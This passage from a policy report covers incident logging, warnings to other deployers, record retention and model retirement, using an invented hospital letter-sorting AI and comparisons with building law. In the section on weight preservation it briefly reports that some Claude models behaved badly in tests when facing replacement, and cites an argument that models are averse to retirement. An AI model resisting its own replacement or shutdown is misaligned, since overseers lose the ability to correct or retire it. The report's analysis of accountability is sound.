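The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by leaving the letter in the patient's file and putting only its reference number and hash in the log. The software firm can then study the log without seeing the child's name or illness. Authorised hospital staff can look up the letter and use the hash to check that it is the same letter. This works less well for a system that searches many sources, because the replies from its tools may contain personal data that the hospital does not store anywhere else. The hospital would have to keep those replies in a restricted part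 of the log.

Staff have privacy interests as well. If managers use the log to discipline clerks for unopened letters, the clerks will soon start opening every letter and closing it unread. The safeguard would then appear in the log to be working when it was not. Reason's condition about indemnity applies here too, and the hospital would learn more by promising not to punish clerks for backlogs they report.

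### Sending the warning to every other user

Suppose 30 hospitals use the letter sorter, each sorts 200 letters a day, and the fault causes one serious delay in every 50,000 letters. A single hospital would see a case about once every 250 working days, or roughly once a year, and might put it down to bad luck. The 30 hospitals together would see one about every eight working days, so someone who received all their reports could spot the pattern within weeks.

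The table below traces the child's case up to the developer of the base model and back down to other hospitals. No single law covers all these steps.

| Who | What they do | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Saves the log and the faulty version; has staff read all letters about children | The firm, including the fact that nobody had read the letter |
| Software firm | Writes fictional letters with similar symptoms and tests the product on them | Its other 29 hospitals at once; the developer; the authorities, if the law requires it |
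| Developer | Tests other versions of the base model on the same letters | Every company it knows to be using an affected version |
| Other companies | Test their own products | Their customers |
| Other hospitals | Search for children's letters that the system marked as routine | The firm, with the number they found |

The firm can use the fictional letters to report the fault without sharing a patient's data, and to help find the cause. If the system marks the letter as urgent once the firm changes the patient's age to 46, the adult training letters are the likely cause, and the warning matters mainly to the firm's own customers. The firm should also give the base model the same letter in English. If the model identifies the danger in English but not in the hospital's language, the fault probably affects other companies' medical products too, and only the developer can reach most of those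 companies.

The firm should warn the other hospitals before it finishes this work. It already knows enough to tell them to read children's letters by hand, and other children may be waiting for appointments that are far too late.

EU law partly covers how information about a problem reaches users. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Medical device law is more direct, requiring a manufacturer that acts to correct a dangerous product to send users a field safety notice.

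Article 55 and SB 53 require developers of base models to report serious incidents to public authorities, but neither requires them to warn the companies that build on those models. A developer may have good reasons to hesitate, since a detailed warning about a security flaw could help attackers, and customers will start to ignore warnings if they receive too many. It may also want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The field safety notice would be a good template for a new duty to warn these companies. The developer could withhold the technical details of an unfixed flaw but would still have to tell users which versions to stop using. For open-weight models, the developer would also have to publish the notice, because it does not know who has copies.

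The building regime is not much better at this. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Mandatory Occurrence Reporting*, a consultation on the scheme, said the reports would help the regulator judge whether a risk was relevant to other buildings. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) says in its strategic plan that it uses mandatory and voluntary reports to identify future risks and will issue guidance when it finds one. But regulations 32 to 37 do not require anyone to warn the owners of other towers with the same faulty fire door, and the required contents of a written report do not specifically include the manufacturer or product name.

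### Public incident databases

A hospital that received no warning could search a public database for its model. The best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely heavily on news reports. A journalist may know a product's name but will seldom know its exact version, and often cannot find out which base model it contains. There seems to be no published figure for how often entries from 2025 and 2026 identify both the model and the version, so it is unclear how useful such a search would be.

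An official database could be better, because the authorities can require companies to state the version and base model in their reports. The authorities could then publish those details without naming the hospital or the patient. Removing the model's name as well would protect the developer's reputation but make the entry almost useless to other users.

Each organisation should also add the incident to its own record and link it to the versions it affects. The hospital should add the log, the report and a correction to the safety case, which had assumed that a clerk read every routine letter. The firm should add the fictional letters to its tests for future releases, and leave some of them out of the warning so that no developer trains a later model on them.

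## Retiring a system and keeping its record

A patient may discover a harm years after the hospital has switched off the system that caused it, so the record has to be kept after the system is retired. English building law and the EU's AI Act both set minimum periods for keeping certain documents, but neither requires an owner to explain why a tower or an AI system simply went out of use.

### Four kinds of retirement

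A developer can end access to a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to the model stopped working two months later. The developer may still have the weights after access ends. A deployer can also switch off its own system, as the hospital group does in the invented example, while other hospitals keep using the same product.

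Deleting the weights is more final. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. A company may also have to recall a product for safety reasons. The AI Act defines a recall as any attempt to have a system returned, taken out of service or disabled once deployers have it.

A recall can be temporary. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company objected to "recalling" a widely used model over what it believed was a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The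 government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations.

If a customer had marked both models "retired" in June, its record would soon have been misleading. The customer would also have needed to keep the government's stated reason separate from Anthropic's guess at the real one.

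No law prescribes the entries below. They are this report's suggestion for what each event should add to the record.

| | Developer ends access | Deployer switches off | Weights deleted | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Cost, a newer model or a known fault | Poor results, end of contract or loss of the base model | Privacy, security or a legal order | The fault, the evidence and who ordered the recall |
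| Date | Notice and last day of access | Last decision, and when staff cut the system's access to other software | Deletion of each copy, including backups | Start, each customer's confirmation, and any end date |
| Replacement | Recommended model and known differences | New system or manual procedure | None | Temporary procedure, then the corrected version |
| Unresolved incidents | Faults that may affect derived models | Cases still waiting because of the system's decisions | Any investigation that may need the weights | People affected whom nobody has traced |
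| Remaining copies | Saved weights and other cloud services | Local copies and escrow deposits | Derived models and outside copies | Systems whose users have not replied |
| Who keeps the file | Developer | Deployer | Whoever deleted the weights | Provider, with a copy for the regulator |

A system's recent decisions remain in effect after it is switched off. The hospital's letter sorter handles about 180 routine letters a day, and patients wait 11 weeks for a routine appointment. When the hospital retires the system, about 9,900 patients will still be waiting in the order it chose. If the system misses one urgent letter a day, about 55 of those patients need to be seen sooner, or five or six if clerks have been catching nine in ten of the mistakes. Staff could reread the whole queue in 330 hours, at two minutes a letter, and should do so before the hospital closes the file.

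### A harm found eight years later

The building periods in this table come from *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024*. The ten-year rule is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The log rules for deployers are in the European Commission's text of Article 26, and those for providers are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The Californian period comes from SB 53.

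| Record | Minimum period | Start of the period | Must it still exist eight years after a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building plans and design information | No end date | – | Yes |
| Building fault reports, complaints, repair records and refusals of a certificate | 7 years | When the owner creates or receives the record | No |
| Contravention notices to residents | 5 years | Date of the notice | No |
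| Technical documentation for an EU high-risk system | 10 years | When the system goes on the market or into service | Only if the decision came in the first two years |
| Automatic logs of an EU high-risk system | A period that suits its purpose, at least 6 months | Not specified | Not necessarily |
| Unredacted material behind a Californian transparency report | 5 years | Not specified | No |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, left the EU periods unchanged.

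Suppose the software firm puts the letter sorter on the market in January 2028 as a high-risk system. In March 2031 a family doctor refers a 35-year-old woman with stomach pains and mentions in the last line of the letter that her mother and brother both had bowel cancer in their forties. The system sends the letter to a dietitian instead of the genetics clinic, and nobody offers her screening. In March 2039 she learns she has advanced bowel cancer.

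The hospital may have deleted the log as early as September 2031. The firm could have thrown away its technical documentation in January 2038, 14 months before the diagnosis. Keeping the records for seven years, as is required for many building records, would also have been too short. Her referral letter may still be in her patient file, but an investigator might not be able to tell which release of the software read it.

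The ten-year rule fails here mainly because the period starts too early. EU medical device law counts ten years from the sale of the last device covered by the same declaration. If the letter sorter were a medical device and the firm sold the last copy in 2032, it would have to keep the documents until 2042. The EU's new product liability rules allow up to 25 years for some claims over injuries that are slow to appear, so a patient could still have a right to sue after the firm had lawfully destroyed the evidence.

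Logs must be kept for at least six months. A hospital could reasonably decide that a medical system's purpose calls for keeping them much longer, but data protection law discourages keeping personal data without a good reason, and many organisations will probably treat the minimum as the normal period. They also cannot rely on the developer's copy. In its June statement, Anthropic described a 30-day retention requirement for Fable customer data, which it uses to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

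A good compromise would be to add a short note to each patient's file recording the release number, the system's answer and whether a clerk opened the letter. The hospital would keep the note for as long as it kept the file. The system sorts about 250,000 letters over five years, so at two kilobytes each the notes would take up only half a gigabyte.

### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI publish schedules for withdrawing their models. The entries below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and statements on preservation, and from OpenAI's schedule.

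| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Exceptions | None listed | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Access afterwards | One older model so far | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Weights afterwards | Kept for at least the company's lifetime | No commitment in the schedule |

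Customers should save the notices they receive, because developers can edit the pages where they post them. Under a notice dated January 2025, Anthropic now recommends replacing Claude 2 with Claude Opus 4.8, which did not exist then. The change helps customers still looking for a replacement, but it prevents investigators from using the page to learn what Anthropic recommended in 2025.

The notice periods also need checking. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, but both appear to be generally available models, which should get six months.

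A customer can lose part of its record when a developer shuts down the tools that store it. OpenAI said it would shut down its stored prompts and its evaluation service on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own software. A company that kept its system instructions only on OpenAI's platform could lose them while the model was still running.

Anthropic made the broadest promise about preserving weights in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The company committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it deprecates, including its analysis of how people used the model and the transcript of an interview with the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight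 Preservation*, said this went further than anything other laboratories had done.

Anthropic's reasons are to help researchers and users who value older models, to take precautions in case models have interests of their own, and to improve safety, since some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. These reasons have little to do with accident investigations. Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that retiring them could harm the alignment of later models.

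The interview is the least useful part of the report for a safety record. Anthropic accepts that its context can bias a model's answers. A list of known faults, open incidents and products still using the model would help an investigator much more, but the commitments do not specifically require one.

*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request. Anthropic did not promise to do this for every model. Its schedule defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so a record should state who can still use the model as well as its official status.

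### Keeping or deleting the weights

Written records cover only what somebody thought to check while the system was running. In the woman's case, an investigator would want to know whether the system overlooked one sentence or regularly ignored family history. With the saved system, the investigator could move that sentence to the top of the letter and run it again, then try a hundred fictional letters with similar histories. If the fault was common, the hospital could search its notes for other patients who needed screening. Finding them could save lives, which is a better reason to keep the weights than establishing blame.

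A model's weights are cheap to store. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so ten releases of that size would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping a model available to the public is much more expensive, and Anthropic says the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

The weights alone may not be enough for an investigator to run a retired model. The investigator also needs the rest of the system's configuration and software that can still load the files. For a hosted model, the investigator needs the developer's cooperation too. Anthropic's commitments do not give customers or regulators the right to run a retired model, and they last only as long as the company exists.

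There are good reasons to delete weights. Every stored copy adds to the risk of theft, and an old model may be easier to misuse than its successors. A model trained on referral letters may be able to repeat parts of them, so keeping it could mean keeping patients' data without their knowledge. If a court or regulator orders deletion for this reason, the company cannot refuse just because the model might be useful one day.

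For most medical systems, it is probably best to keep an encrypted copy of the weights offline with an independent company and set a fixed date for reviewing whether to keep it. If the owner has to delete the weights sooner, it should first run a wide range of test letters through the model and save the answers. It should also keep the hash of the weights so that an investigator can identify the model if another copy turns up.

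### Models that outlive their base

Withdrawing a base model may not stop the models derived from it. On OpenAI's service, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027, the same day as the base model. Microsoft has scheduled the retirement of fine-tuned versions on its Foundry service for 31 March 2027. Anthropic's models can also have different retirement dates on other companies' cloud platforms. The record therefore has to name the service as well as the model.

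A company that holds its own fine-tuned weights may be able to run them for years. Suppose the developer in the hospital example withdraws its base model in 2031 and the letter sorter stays in use until 2033. The hospital can probably carry on if the developer withdrew the model to save money, but the firm needs to test the letter sorter immediately if the developer had found a dangerous fault. The firm can't tell which reason applies from a notice that reads only "deprecated".

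Support for the base model may end before the derived product is retired. The developer's staff move to newer models, and links to the old model card may stop working. The firm that makes the derived product should save the base model's documentation while it can. The developer should keep accepting fault reports and sending warnings for as long as it knows customers are using derived models. If the base model is open-weight, the developer should keep its public page up even after that.

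A fine-tuned system can also depend on its base model. If the firm saved only the changes that fine-tuning made, nobody can run the system again once every copy of the base model is deleted.

### What the building rules leave out

The English regulations on keeping information do not mention demolition. The accountable person's duties apply to an occupied building, so the duty to keep the golden thread seems to end when the last residents leave for good. Some of the information, such as the evacuation strategy, is no longer needed then, but a demolition contractor still needs to know how the structure is supported. Separate health and safety law requires the client to give contractors relevant information, but this is of limited help if a previous owner has already thrown away the drawings.

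The regulations also do not require anyone to keep the record after the building is demolished. An engineer investigating a cladding failure on another tower might want to know how the same panels performed on the demolished one, and the owner's file could be the only source.

A rule for AI should fill this gap and also cover restarting retired systems. Unlike a demolished tower, a retired model could be back in use within minutes if an engineer has a saved copy, and it could run without the filters and human checks that once made it acceptable.

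### The hospital's retirement entry

This entry is invented, like the rest of the example. The hospital writes it when it switches off the letter sorter in 2033.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Letter sorter, releases 2.1 to 4.2, with the dates of use and hashes for each |
| Event | The hospital switched it off; other hospitals still use the product |
| Reason | The firm's new owner raised the price; weak results for children also contributed |
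| Dates | In use from March 2028; last letter sorted on 31 March 2033; access to the appointment system removed the same day |
| Replacement | Clerks sort letters by hand until a new system passes its tests |
| Patients still waiting | 9,900; staff reread every letter by 14 April and moved 23 patients to urgent appointments |
| Unresolved incidents | One complaint about a late referral; the firm has the case number |
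| Base model | Developer ended access in 2031, citing cost; it has reported no safety fault |
| Remaining copies | Every release, with the software to run it, encrypted at an escrow company; the firm's own copies; none at the hospital |
| Retention | Notes on each letter for as long as the patient's file; safety record until 2058; saved systems until a review in 2043 |
| Who keeps the file | Head of medical records, or whoever takes over that job after a merger |
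| Restarting | Offline only, for an investigation, with the safety lead's written approval |
| Gaps | No logs for the first four months; the developer never said how much medical text in the hospital's language it had tested |

When the woman receives her diagnosis in 2039, the head of medical records can see from the note in her file which release read her letter, and ask the escrow company for that release.
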